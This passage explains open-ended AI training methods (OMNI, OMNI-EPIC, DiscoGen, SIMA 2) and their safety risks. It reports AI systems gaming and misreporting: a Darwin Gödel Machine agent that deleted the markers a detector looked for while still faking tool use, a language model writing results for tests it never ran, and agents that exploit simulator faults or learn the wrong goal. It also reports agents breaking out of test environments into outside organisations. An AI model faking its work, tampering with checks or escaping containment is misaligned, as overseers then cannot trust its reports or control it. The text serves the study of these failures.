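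OMNI combines this judge with a measure of learning progress. The algorithm tracks each task's success rate with two running averages, a fast one, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a slow one, $p_{\text{gradual}}$, and compares them:

$$\mathrm{LP} = \big|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|.$$

The function $f$ magnifies differences between low success rates, so early progress on a hard task counts for more. Taking the absolute value also directs practice to tasks the agent is forgetting. A level decided by a coin toss has a steady success rate of about 0.5, so its learning progress stays near zero. This largely removes the problem that chance causes for estimates of regret.

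Tedious tasks can also show learning progress, though. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can make real progress on collecting two, then three. OMNI therefore has the language model label each task as interesting or boring, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the weight of the boring ones by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed equal progress, an agent whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone would spend 14% of its practice on the interesting ones. With the language model's labels, it would spend over 99% on them.

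Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a 2D version of Minecraft, with the 15 interesting tasks, the 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 that the agent could never do. They also tested it in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks that agents learned over ten runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time.

| How tasks were chosen | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
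|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The judge helped even on the boring tasks, probably because the skills behind the interesting ones carry over. It also did almost as well as an ideal judge built for comparison. But the researchers had decided in advance that repeats, combinations and rewordings of the interesting tasks were boring. The results therefore show that a language model can recognise redundancy, but not that it would keep an odd idea whose use appears only later, such as the alien face that became a car in Picbreeder.

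*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, 2024) extended the method from choosing tasks to writing them. A language model reads related tasks from an archive, including some that agents failed, and proposes a new one. A language model then writes the task as Python code for a physics simulator, including the reward and a separate test of success. If the code does not run, the model tries up to five times to repair it. Another check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. An agent then starts from the policy that solved the most similar task and trains on the new one. If the agent fails, the model revises the task a limited number of times before recording it as a failure.

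In the run the paper describes in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. Some new tasks clearly followed from earlier results. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned it. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. The language model can use failures this way because it can guess which part of a task was too hard, which a regret score does not show.

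An environment written as code also provides a reward, which Genie's worlds lack, but the code may not match the intended task. In a study with 50 participants, the automatic test of success matched people's judgments 72.7% of the time. The test is separate from the reward, so it does not affect what the agent learns on that task, but it determines what enters the archive and therefore what the system builds on next.

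Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version without an archive and another without a judge of interestingness. The full system covered a significantly wider range of tasks and scored higher on a count of tasks that were new, interesting and eventually solved. The second result is weaker evidence for the judge because a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, which favours a system that selects tasks with a similar model. The count was still rising when the runs ended, and the researchers say it rose for as long as they could afford to run the system. A run of a few dozen tasks is little evidence of whether the rise would continue for thousands.

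### Raileanu's proposal for automating research

In a 2026 talk, Raileanu applied these ideas to scientific research, and above all to research on AI itself. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) describes her recipe, which has three parts:

- **Reinforcement learning**, for problems where somebody can measure progress. Her example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which no human would have played.
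- **Divergent search**, which keeps a varied population of ideas and rewards novelty and interestingness as well as performance. The aim is to find new problems and not only better answers to old ones.
- **Meta-learning**, which trains an agent across many research tasks so that it gets better at discovery in general.

The argument for divergent search follows Stanley and Lehman's book. Nobody in the 1800s could have invented the personal computer by improving the abacus, because the computer depended on the vacuum tube, which was developed for radio.

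MLGym, which Raileanu's team released in 2025, puts the first part into practice. It is a sandbox in which a language-model agent runs commands, edits files and experiments on machine-learning problems. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) lists its 13 tasks, which include predicting house prices, classifying images, modelling language, playing the video game Breakout and finding strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Each task produces a single score, and the agent tries to beat the task's baseline.

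Agents could beat baselines in MLGym, but mostly by adjusting settings and swapping in known architectures. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2026) attributes this partly to the tasks, which give the agent a complete working program and so encourage small changes. Existing suites also usually test a method on the same problem the agent developed it on, and they have too few tasks to train an agent without overfitting.

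### DiscoGen and its 99 billion tasks

Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks. Seven choices define a task: the field of machine learning; the parts of the algorithm the agent may change; the datasets for developing the method; the hidden datasets for testing it; a technical variant, such as whether the network has memory; the goal (performance, energy or speed); and whether the agent starts from an empty file or a working baseline.

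In one example, the agent must invent a loss function and a network design for reinforcement learning. It can experiment in two environments, and the final test uses two others it never sees. DiscoGen creates the test only after the agent has finished and overwrites any changes the agent made to other files, so the agent cannot raise its score by tampering with the evaluation.

For a field with $m$ changeable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ technical variants, the number of tasks is

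$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1).$$

The 2 and the 3 are the numbers of starting points and goals. The first bracket is the number of ways to choose at least one part to change. The second is the number of ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one dataset for development and one for testing. Language modelling has three parts, four datasets and two variants, which gives $6 \times 2 \times 7 \times 50 = 4{,}200$ tasks.

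The 14 fields contain about 99.3 billion tasks in total, though Air Street Press puts the figure at more than 400 million. Neither number is a good measure of variety. About 98% of the 99.3 billion tasks come from one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, because it has 17 datasets and each extra dataset almost triples the count. The median field has about 60,000 tasks. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the field first and then the task, so that the largest fields do not dominate the sample.

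Agents rank differently on different tasks, which is a better sign of variety. The average correlation between rankings was about 0.4, so doing well on one task only partly predicts doing well on another.

For evaluation, Goldie and colleagues also made DiscoBench, a fixed set of just over 70 DiscoGen tasks. They ran MLGym's agent on it with three open models, three times per task, and compared the results with those of standard human-designed algorithms using Elo ratings, a system from chess that summarises how often one competitor beats another.

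| Competitor | Runs with a working solution | Elo on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | not applicable | 1,144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 931 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 928 |

A gap of 146 points means that the standard algorithms would beat the best agent in about 70% of comparisons. The agents often failed to produce working code, and failed more often when they had to change every part of an algorithm at once. The result is worse than it first appears, because the agents could have matched the baseline by writing out the well-known method. However, the researchers chose three open models, partly for cost, and say that stronger models would better show the best that current models can do.

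The other experiment tested the meta-learning idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the research agent's prompt based on how the agent did on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks, making 30 revisions in each case. The researchers then tested the agent on DiscoBench, including fields they had left out of the tuning.

| Tasks used for tuning | Elo, familiar fields | Elo, held-out fields (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
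| 1 | 965 | 983 (954–1,011) |
| 5 | 978 | 994 (966–1,022) |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 (973–1,028) |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 (995–1,052) |

Results improved as the tasks became more varied, and the prompts tuned on 30 tasks contained more general advice about research. But the gain on held-out fields is small. The 41 points between 1 and 30 tasks correspond to winning about 56% of comparisons, and the intervals overlap slightly. Four scores would also come out in increasing order by chance one time in 24. The experiment is weak evidence that discovery skills transfer between fields, and it changed only the agent's prompt.

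DiscoGen is not clearly a DeepMind project, although Air Street Press credits it to Raileanu's team. The paper lists no author under Google DeepMind; Raileanu appears under UCL, and most of the others are at Oxford. Goldie and colleagues thank Edward Hughes, the position paper's first author, for advice. Their aims also differ from the position paper's. They say it is safer to build agents that are superhuman at specific things than a poorly understood general superintelligence, and they present DiscoGen as a way to keep people in charge of choosing the problems. DiscoGen therefore leaves out the second part of Raileanu's recipe, in which the system finds its own problems.

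### The missing signal

Raileanu says the missing piece is a way to reward novelty or good taste, which nobody knows how to do. "The key is, do you have the right signal?" she asked in the talk. Search works well once there is something to measure. For now, she would use a language model to estimate what people would find interesting, but she regards this as a stopgap.

Choosing stepping stones is difficult partly because a search has to decide which ones to keep before anyone has built on them. One could test whether a language model can do this by showing it only the early part of an archive and checking whether the entries it picks became ancestors of later successes. Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC includes such a test.

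Raileanu's evidence for the gap is that agents improve quickly on open research problems and then stall, while human experts keep improving. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) supports her with a comparison of agents and people in AtCoder's heuristic programming contests, where contestants spend days improving approximate solutions to hard problems. Agents made their largest gains early, then flattened out, and the ten best human contestants eventually overtook them. Doubling the number of independent attempts raises a rating by about the same amount each time. At large budgets the agents did no better than this, while the human contestants' gains grew with each doubling, which suggests that the humans were still learning from feedback. Only one of the comparisons measured agents and people on the same time scale, so the evidence is stronger for the shapes of the curves than for relative speed.

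Agents behave similarly on research tasks. In *ResearchGym* (2026), gains typically levelled off after about nine hours, and agents spent much of the remaining time on retries and near-identical experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) follows two agents on longer projects. One considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never revised its approach again although it had 110 hours left. The other declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper. Each agent spent less than half of its model-use budget.

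A missing reward cannot be the whole explanation, because AtCoder's contests have an exact score. Long sessions seem to cause some of the trouble. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that agents at first improve faster than repeated independent attempts would, but fall behind them as the session grows, so several short sessions can beat one long one. In one case, agents kept declaring their solutions optimal and waiting, even when prompted to continue. Better software around the model might fix this. An exact score may also mislead an agent as the deceptive maze misled the robots, since a new approach usually scores worse at first than a polished old one. The contest results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

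Some systems keep improving during long runs. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), a system called AiScientist starts more slowly than two comparison systems on a set of machine-learning competitions but continues to gain after they level off. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports gains throughout 72-hour runs, whereas earlier systems got worse because they overfitted. These results weaken the claim that agents must plateau after a few hours. But people set the problems and defined the scores for both systems, so neither result shows whether an agent can tell which problems are worth working on. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines how agents frame problems and how new their ideas are, as well as their scores. It found that agents can sometimes reach competitive solutions but that "genuine innovation remains rare".

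## What can go wrong when a system sets and marks its own tasks

In ordinary machine learning, people choose the tasks, supply the environment and decide what counts as success, so they have several chances to notice a mistake. A loop like SIMA 2's leaves most of those decisions to models, so a fault in one part becomes input for the others.

Hughes and colleagues name several such faults, including goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming, and treat solving them as part of the "minimum specifications" for an open-ended system worth building. They offer no experiments on these faults, and most of the evidence comes from small games and one programming agent that rewrites its own code.

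### Tasks that teach nothing, or the wrong thing

A task setter can drift towards impossible tasks if its reward favours failure, as when an adversary walls off the goal of a maze, and towards trivial ones if its reward or instructions favour success. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton and colleagues prompted Gemini for tasks that the agent could probably achieve. This prevents impossible tasks but encourages trivial ones, because the agent is most likely to achieve tasks it has already mastered. Feeding the agent's results back to the task setter counteracts this. Gemini also receives no reward when the agent succeeds, so it lacks the incentive to keep tasks easy that a task setter trained on the agent's score would have.

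A system that practises whatever it is bad at can gain abilities that nobody chose to train. In the Viking game ASKA, the SIMA team instructed the task setter to focus on skills such as crafting and building. A setter that looked only for weaknesses would probably have assigned a lot of fighting, which SIMA 2 was bad at. That would be harmless in a game, but a hypothetical agent practising on an ordinary computer might be bad at getting round access controls, and the same rule would then make that a priority. The ASKA run suggests that a short instruction can keep a task setter on the intended skills, at least while the tasks are simple.

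The products of the search can be harmful too. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on drug design in which researchers had a model that normally avoided toxic molecules look for them instead. It quickly proposed known chemical weapons along with many new candidates. The researchers chose that goal, so the case shows what such a search can find but is little evidence of whether a search would pursue that goal by itself. Hughes and colleagues add that the danger grows when a system can act on its creations immediately.

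They suggest borrowing methods from reinforcement learning, where exploration raises similar worries. One is impact regularisation, which reduces the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than the task requires. This suits a cleaning robot better than an open-ended search, which is meant to produce effects nobody has seen before. A penalty strong enough to prevent dangerous novelty could also prevent much of the useful kind.

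### Agents that exploit the simulator

An agent trained in a learned simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, as David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber found in *World Models* (2018), an early and influential paper on such simulators. They trained a neural network to predict a scene from the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player scores by staying alive. A small agent then practised only in these predictions. It found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, and scored very highly. In the real game, where the monsters kept firing, it did no better than random play.

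Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random, because a fault that appears only some of the time is harder to exploit. Agents that practised in a moderately randomised version did well in the real game, but too much randomness made the results worse.

An agent can come to depend on a simulator's faults without looking for them, because training selects whatever scores best. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 strategies that would each earn 10 points in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The best-scoring strategy will appear to earn about 15 points, but the agent will earn only 10 by adopting it. The more strategies the agent tries, the larger the gap between the simulated score and the real one.

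An automatic curriculum can add a second round of selection, one that favors worlds with simulator faults. If it estimates regret from the best score so far in each world, a world where a fault once allowed a very high score will seem to offer a lot to learn, and the curriculum will return to it.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent could read the simulator's internal memory, so it had more to exploit than SIMA 2, which saw only the screen. But Ha and Schmidhuber could find the problem because they could test their agent in the real game. The SIMA team reported tests of its Genie-trained agent only in other Genie worlds, and any fault shared by the training and test worlds would have raised scores in both.

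### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the world and the reward are both correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun, where it starts at the left of the level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

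Training had not distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", and going right is apparently easier to learn. The agent might also have learned to head for the wall, so the researchers ran further tests, which favoured "go right".

This kind of failure is potentially more dangerous than incompetence. An agent that falls apart in a new setting can cause accidents, whereas one that keeps its skills can use them to reach very bad outcomes. To separate the two cases formally, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

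$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities for the path an agent takes. The first is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards. The second is its probability if the agent is following some fixed rule $d$ with no goal behind it. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation fits its behaviour better, on average, than the second. The researchers checked the definition in a small grid world, where they could calculate both probabilities.

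The same pattern appeared in other games. A mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewarded opening chests, keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

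CoinRun's designers built the game to test generalisation, so its levels already varied a great deal, but that variety didn't prevent the failure. Varying the coin's position helped: placing it randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it far more often. DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

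A curriculum of generated worlds could easily leave an agent confusing an object with its location. A model trained on ordinary footage tends to put things where they usually are. If the lollipops in Genie's sweet shops were nearly always on the counter, an agent could earn full marks by learning to walk to counters.

### Training against the worst case

One remedy is to have the curriculum search for the rare levels in which pursuing the two goals leads to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the regret-based methods used in maze curricula can do this. Michael Dennis is one of its seven authors.

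Their argument starts from the fact that training never reaches the exact optimum. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop with this mouse. In general, rewarding the average score permits the wrong goal whenever the share of levels that reveal it, $\alpha$, is no larger than the training tolerance, $\varepsilon$.

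Minimax-regret training minimises the agent's largest regret instead, so it does not matter how rare the revealing levels are. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in each of them, and a perfect adversary would show it nothing else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole level, which means that some policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal therefore satisfies

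$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every level } \theta,$$

and its average regret cannot exceed $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels it meets later. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its shortfall. If the agent cannot see everything, the bound also has to include whatever regret is unavoidable.

The experiments used three simple grid games. In each, the researchers varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on revealing levels. Under the baseline, which selected levels at random, agents learned the intended goal only when a substantial share of the levels were revealing.

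| Game | Intended goal | Tempting substitute | Share needed with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They compared this with PLR, which replays levels that have high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked well below that. The best combination was ACCEL with the exact best achievable score for each level, which the researchers calculated by solving the level with a separate program. It succeeded in all three games at every share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. Most realistic tasks have no program that can solve them this way.

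In the keys game, ACCEL did worse than random selection when it used a practical estimate of regret based on the agent's best score so far on each level. Levels with few chests seldom yield a high score by luck, so the estimate of the achievable score was too low, the regret looked small, and ACCEL selected too few of the levels that mattered. PLR was less affected, apparently because it has less freedom to act on a bad estimate.

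The method also cannot find levels that are missing from its supply. When no revealing levels existed at the start, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. In the main experiments, the researchers had chosen edits that could not create such levels.

The method needs a reliable reward even in unusual levels. In a grid game this is easy, because the program tracks where the cheese is. In a loop like SIMA 2's, the reward comes from a model that scores video, and that model is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these situations and leave the problem to future work.

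The researchers are nonetheless optimistic that the approach will improve as AI does, since a more capable system would also make a more capable adversary. The keys game gives some reason for doubt, because the more flexible adversary did worse there. More capability will help only if it also improves the estimate of regret. The researchers also pass on a warning that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more skilfully.

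### Gaming the judge

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned something else. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent earns the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Using a model as the judge gives the agent many ways to do this, because the judge can be wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

Suppose an agent that honestly attempts a task succeeds 30% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of successes and 5% of failures. The judge then approves about 31% of honest attempts. Now suppose the agent occasionally stops in front of something that resembles the target, and the judge wrongly approves half of these attempts. If this happens in only 1% of early attempts, the judge's overall rate of false approval rises from 5% to less than 6%, so a test on early attempts would barely detect the problem. But training will make the trick more common,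 because the judge approves it more often than it approves honest attempts.

Tuning a judge to human preferences before the agent trains, as the SIMA team did, can cover only the behaviour in the recorded attempts. The agent keeps changing during training, so the judge needs fresh checks against human judgement throughout.

The clearest case of gaming in a self-improving system comes from outside DeepMind. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that edits its own code. Clune is one of the senior authors, and the work involved the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Proofs of this kind are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It works as follows:

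1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent's record on programming tasks goes to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

Only the software around the language model evolves, including the tools for editing files and the routine for trying several solutions and picking the best. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

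During this work the researchers noticed that the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out results for tests it had never run. They ran a separate experiment to see whether the system could fix this problem itself. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, based on whether it had faked any tool use and whether it had used its tools throughout. The researchers detected faked tool use from special markers in the agents' logs, which they told the agents not to change.

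Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 honestly, by keeping better records of its tool use and removing text about tools it had not run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had removed the markers the detector looked for and was still faking tool use.

This is a single experiment with a small test, and the researchers don't say how often gaming occurred. Still, the gamed solution scored higher than the honest one and took less work to find. An archive that favours high scorers as parents would also favour the gamed solution's descendants. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-editing, and report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

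Hiding the test will be less effective against an agent that learns by reinforcement, because it can find a judge's weaknesses by trial and error without seeing the judge. Here, a complete record of every change let the researchers read the code and find the trick. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* acknowledges that this case was easy to detect and that preventing such behaviour needs more work. A change to a few lines of code is also much easier to read than a change to the millions of parameters in a network like SIMA 2's.

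### Errors that pass to the next generation

According to Sakana AI, the invented log of test results stayed in the text that the agent worked from, and the agent later proceeded as if its changes had passed every test. The same could happen on a larger scale when a successor system trains on its predecessor's output.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their system without an archive, in which each agent could only build on the latest working one. A poor modification then made later improvements harder, and this version did worse than the full one on both sets of tasks. In the full version, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score. The archive therefore gives some protection against inherited faults that show up in the score, but not against faults that are missed because the score is gamed. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out qualities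 such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

A related worry is model collapse, which can happen when models train repeatedly on text or images that earlier models produced. Rare material tends to disappear first. If one in every 1,000 examples shows some unusual situation, and the next model learns from 1,000 examples generated by the last, there is a 37% chance that none of them will show it. Later models then can't recover it from their predecessors' output. The unusual cases are often the ones that matter for goals, as the misplaced coins in CoinRun did.

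Hughes and colleagues see changing data as an opportunity for models combined with open-ended search. They can be right, depending on where the new data comes from. A system gains information about the world when it tries something and observes the result, but not when it copies its own output.

Later systems may also be able to change how they improve themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these to save computation, and regard letting the system edit them as promising future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents already allow changes to the procedure that makes the modifications. This could speed up improvement, but it would also expose more of the system to the kind of tampering that removed the markers. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one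 part of a system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it, but they have not built this.

### The case for practising in generated worlds

The main reply to these concerns is that it is safer for a system to make mistakes in a generated world than in the real one. The SIMA team calls its games and simulations a "safe testbed", since an agent's mistakes in a game like ASKA hurt nobody. The experiments with cheese and keys also support using such worlds to find failures before release, because a regret-seeking curriculum found situations that random practice almost never produced. Genie could, in principle, generate rare situations that would be unsafe to stage, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues list generative models like it among the environments where agents could be trained on them.

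Varied practice also makes skills more robust. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent improved itself using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it kept its advantage with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the original scored 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%. These results are good evidence that the improvements were not specific to one model or one set of tasks.

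CoinRun showed that an agent's ability can carry over to new settings while the intended goal does not. More varied training corrects a wrong goal only if it includes situations that distinguish that goal from the right one, and only if the reward is accurate in those situations. A thousand more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right would have made the agent better at running right. A curriculum designer who knows about the confusion can fix it easily, as the 2% result shows. Regret-based search is the most promising method so far for the harder cases that nobody has thought of, though its best results depended on knowing exactly the highest score possible.

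Safety during training also depends on how well the agents are contained. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. Those agents were weak by the standards of 2026. That year, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face from a test environment, as the evaluation group METR reported in August, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A generated world such as Genie's is easier to isolate than a programming sandbox, because the agent needs only pictures and a set of controls. But it protects people only during training, and an agent that leaves it keeps whatever goals and habits the loop has rewarded.

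## Keeping open-ended systems understandable and steerable

People can correct a system's bad goals and habits only if they notice them, usually by investigating behavior they didn't expect. This is harder with an open-ended system because, by definition, its artifacts become less and less predictable to anyone whose knowledge stays fixed. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, describing such systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design".

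The conflict is less complete than it sounds, because an overseer can keep learning. A safety test done today will reveal less and less about the system's later outputs, but someone who studies every output as it arrives also gets better at predicting the rest. To keep up, this person needs the next output never to be too surprising. In the notation of the 2024 definition, where $\ell(t,T)$ is the error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing $t$ artifacts, this means

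$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,t+1)] \le B \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $B$ is the largest surprise the overseer can handle. The coin-tossing walker meets this requirement. The expected error for its next position is always 1, however uncertain its position a thousand tosses ahead. Novelty and oversight are therefore compatible in principle.

However, the definition does not include this requirement. Suppose the walker's steps grow, so that it moves one unit on the first toss, two on the second and $n$ on the $n$th. Each toss still to come adds the square of its length to the expected squared error:

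$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} s^2.$$

The sum grows with $T$ and shrinks as $t$ rises, so this walk is both novel and learnable. But the expected error for the next position is 121 after ten tosses and 10,201 after a hundred. An observer who saw every output would keep learning but still fall further behind. Whether people can oversee an open-ended system therefore depends on how fast its outputs change compared with how fast people learn, and the 2024 definition does not limit this ratio.

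### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had already asked, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), four years before the 2024 paper, whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They distinguish the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter wants, from the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm rewards. Agents that can learn also develop incentives of their own.

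In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. The designer is more like someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds, so the effects of a rule are harder to foresee.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which favoured only survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence. Human desires diverged from what evolution favoured, as birth control shows. Most safety researchers would regard a similar divergence in an AI as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues think it may sometimes be desirable, because love, justice and creativity would look inefficient to a society that cared only about maximising reproduction. They also worry that a powerful AI bound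 to a slightly wrong objective could do enormous damage pursuing it.

This is a weak reason to hope that agents will turn out well if they outgrow their incentives. Humans approve of where human values ended up because they hold those values. Someone who had set up evolution to have as many descendants as possible would see birth control as a failure, and people who build an open-ended AI would be in that person's position. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that safety may depend on whether the agents share human values or respect the moral worth of humans. They suggest this is more likely if moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, is correct.

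Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues instead that AIs which vary and compete will undergo natural selection, which tends to favour selfishness. An agent that breaks a rule whenever it can avoid being caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will generally do better. He also expects the systems programmers constrain least to improve fastest and drift furthest from what the programmers intended.

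Hendrycks's argument rests on evolutionary theory and hypothetical scenarios, and mainly concerns competition between companies and between governments. A laboratory that runs a single search can decide which agents survive, so the outcome is not inevitable there, but the laboratory has to select for the right thing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's test for faked tool use gave its top score to an agent that had removed the evidence, which is what he would predict when selection depends on a score alone.

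Attempts to steer biological systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so directed selection can quickly reshape the products of an open-ended process. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. One plausible reason is that breeders see the results of each generation before choosing which animals to breed next, whereas people who release a species may be unable to take it back.

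Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that would make the question more precise. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random choices. If the copies produce similar things, developers can use trial runs to predict what the main run will produce. If the copies diverge widely, a safe trial run is little evidence that the next run will be safe.

Another proposal uses a grid like the one in MAP-Elites, where each cell stands for a kind of solution. The search must find good solutions for a list of desirable cells without ever finding one for a list of forbidden cells. A simpler version asks a robot to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever hitting a wall. These tests are valuable because, if just trying a dangerous artifact does harm, filtering the results afterwards is too late. Ecoffet and colleagues did not run the experiments,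 and say that they offer "few confident recommendations".

### The five concerns in the 2024 paper

Hughes and colleagues organise the risks around how people and AI systems create knowledge and pass it to each other. They name five concerns: what the AI creates and does, whether people understand it, whether they can guide it, how society adapts, and what emerges from all of these together. The first includes goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming.

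They ask only that people at least partially grasp the significance of new artifacts. One approach is interpretability, which tries to explain a system by examining its internal workings, but at present this would take a formidable effort in each field the system works in. Automated interpretability, in which one AI explains another, might scale better, but it would need to explain anything the system could discover. Ecoffet and colleagues had pointed out that a search may also produce new kinds of network, which would be harder to understand, and that neuroscientists are still far from reverse-engineering the brain.

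Hughes and colleagues also suggest choosing designs that are easier to explain, or that aim to teach people. A system that must explain each result before continuing will produce fewer results, but the requirement would directly limit how far it could get ahead of its overseers' understanding.

Understanding an open-ended system is not enough to steer it, because it often lacks a well-defined objective that someone could change. People can choose among its outputs, as visitors to Picbreeder did, but there may be far too many to look at. Hughes and colleagues therefore want the system to bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention. Whatever selects these artifacts then becomes critical to safety, because people are unlikely to ask about artifacts they never see.

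They regard steering an open-ended system without making it less open-ended as an unsolved problem. Solving it would also make the system more useful, since the same controls could keep it working on worthwhile problems. Usefulness and safety can still conflict. A better method for altering viruses, for example, could help both a vaccine developer and someone who wants to start a pandemic.

The social concern is that new artifacts may affect markets, communities and governments before anyone has prepared for them. Regulators who act early know little about the artifact, but if they wait, it may be too entrenched to remove. Hughes and colleagues recommend that governance adapt quickly and retrospectively, but do not say who should do this or what powers they would need.

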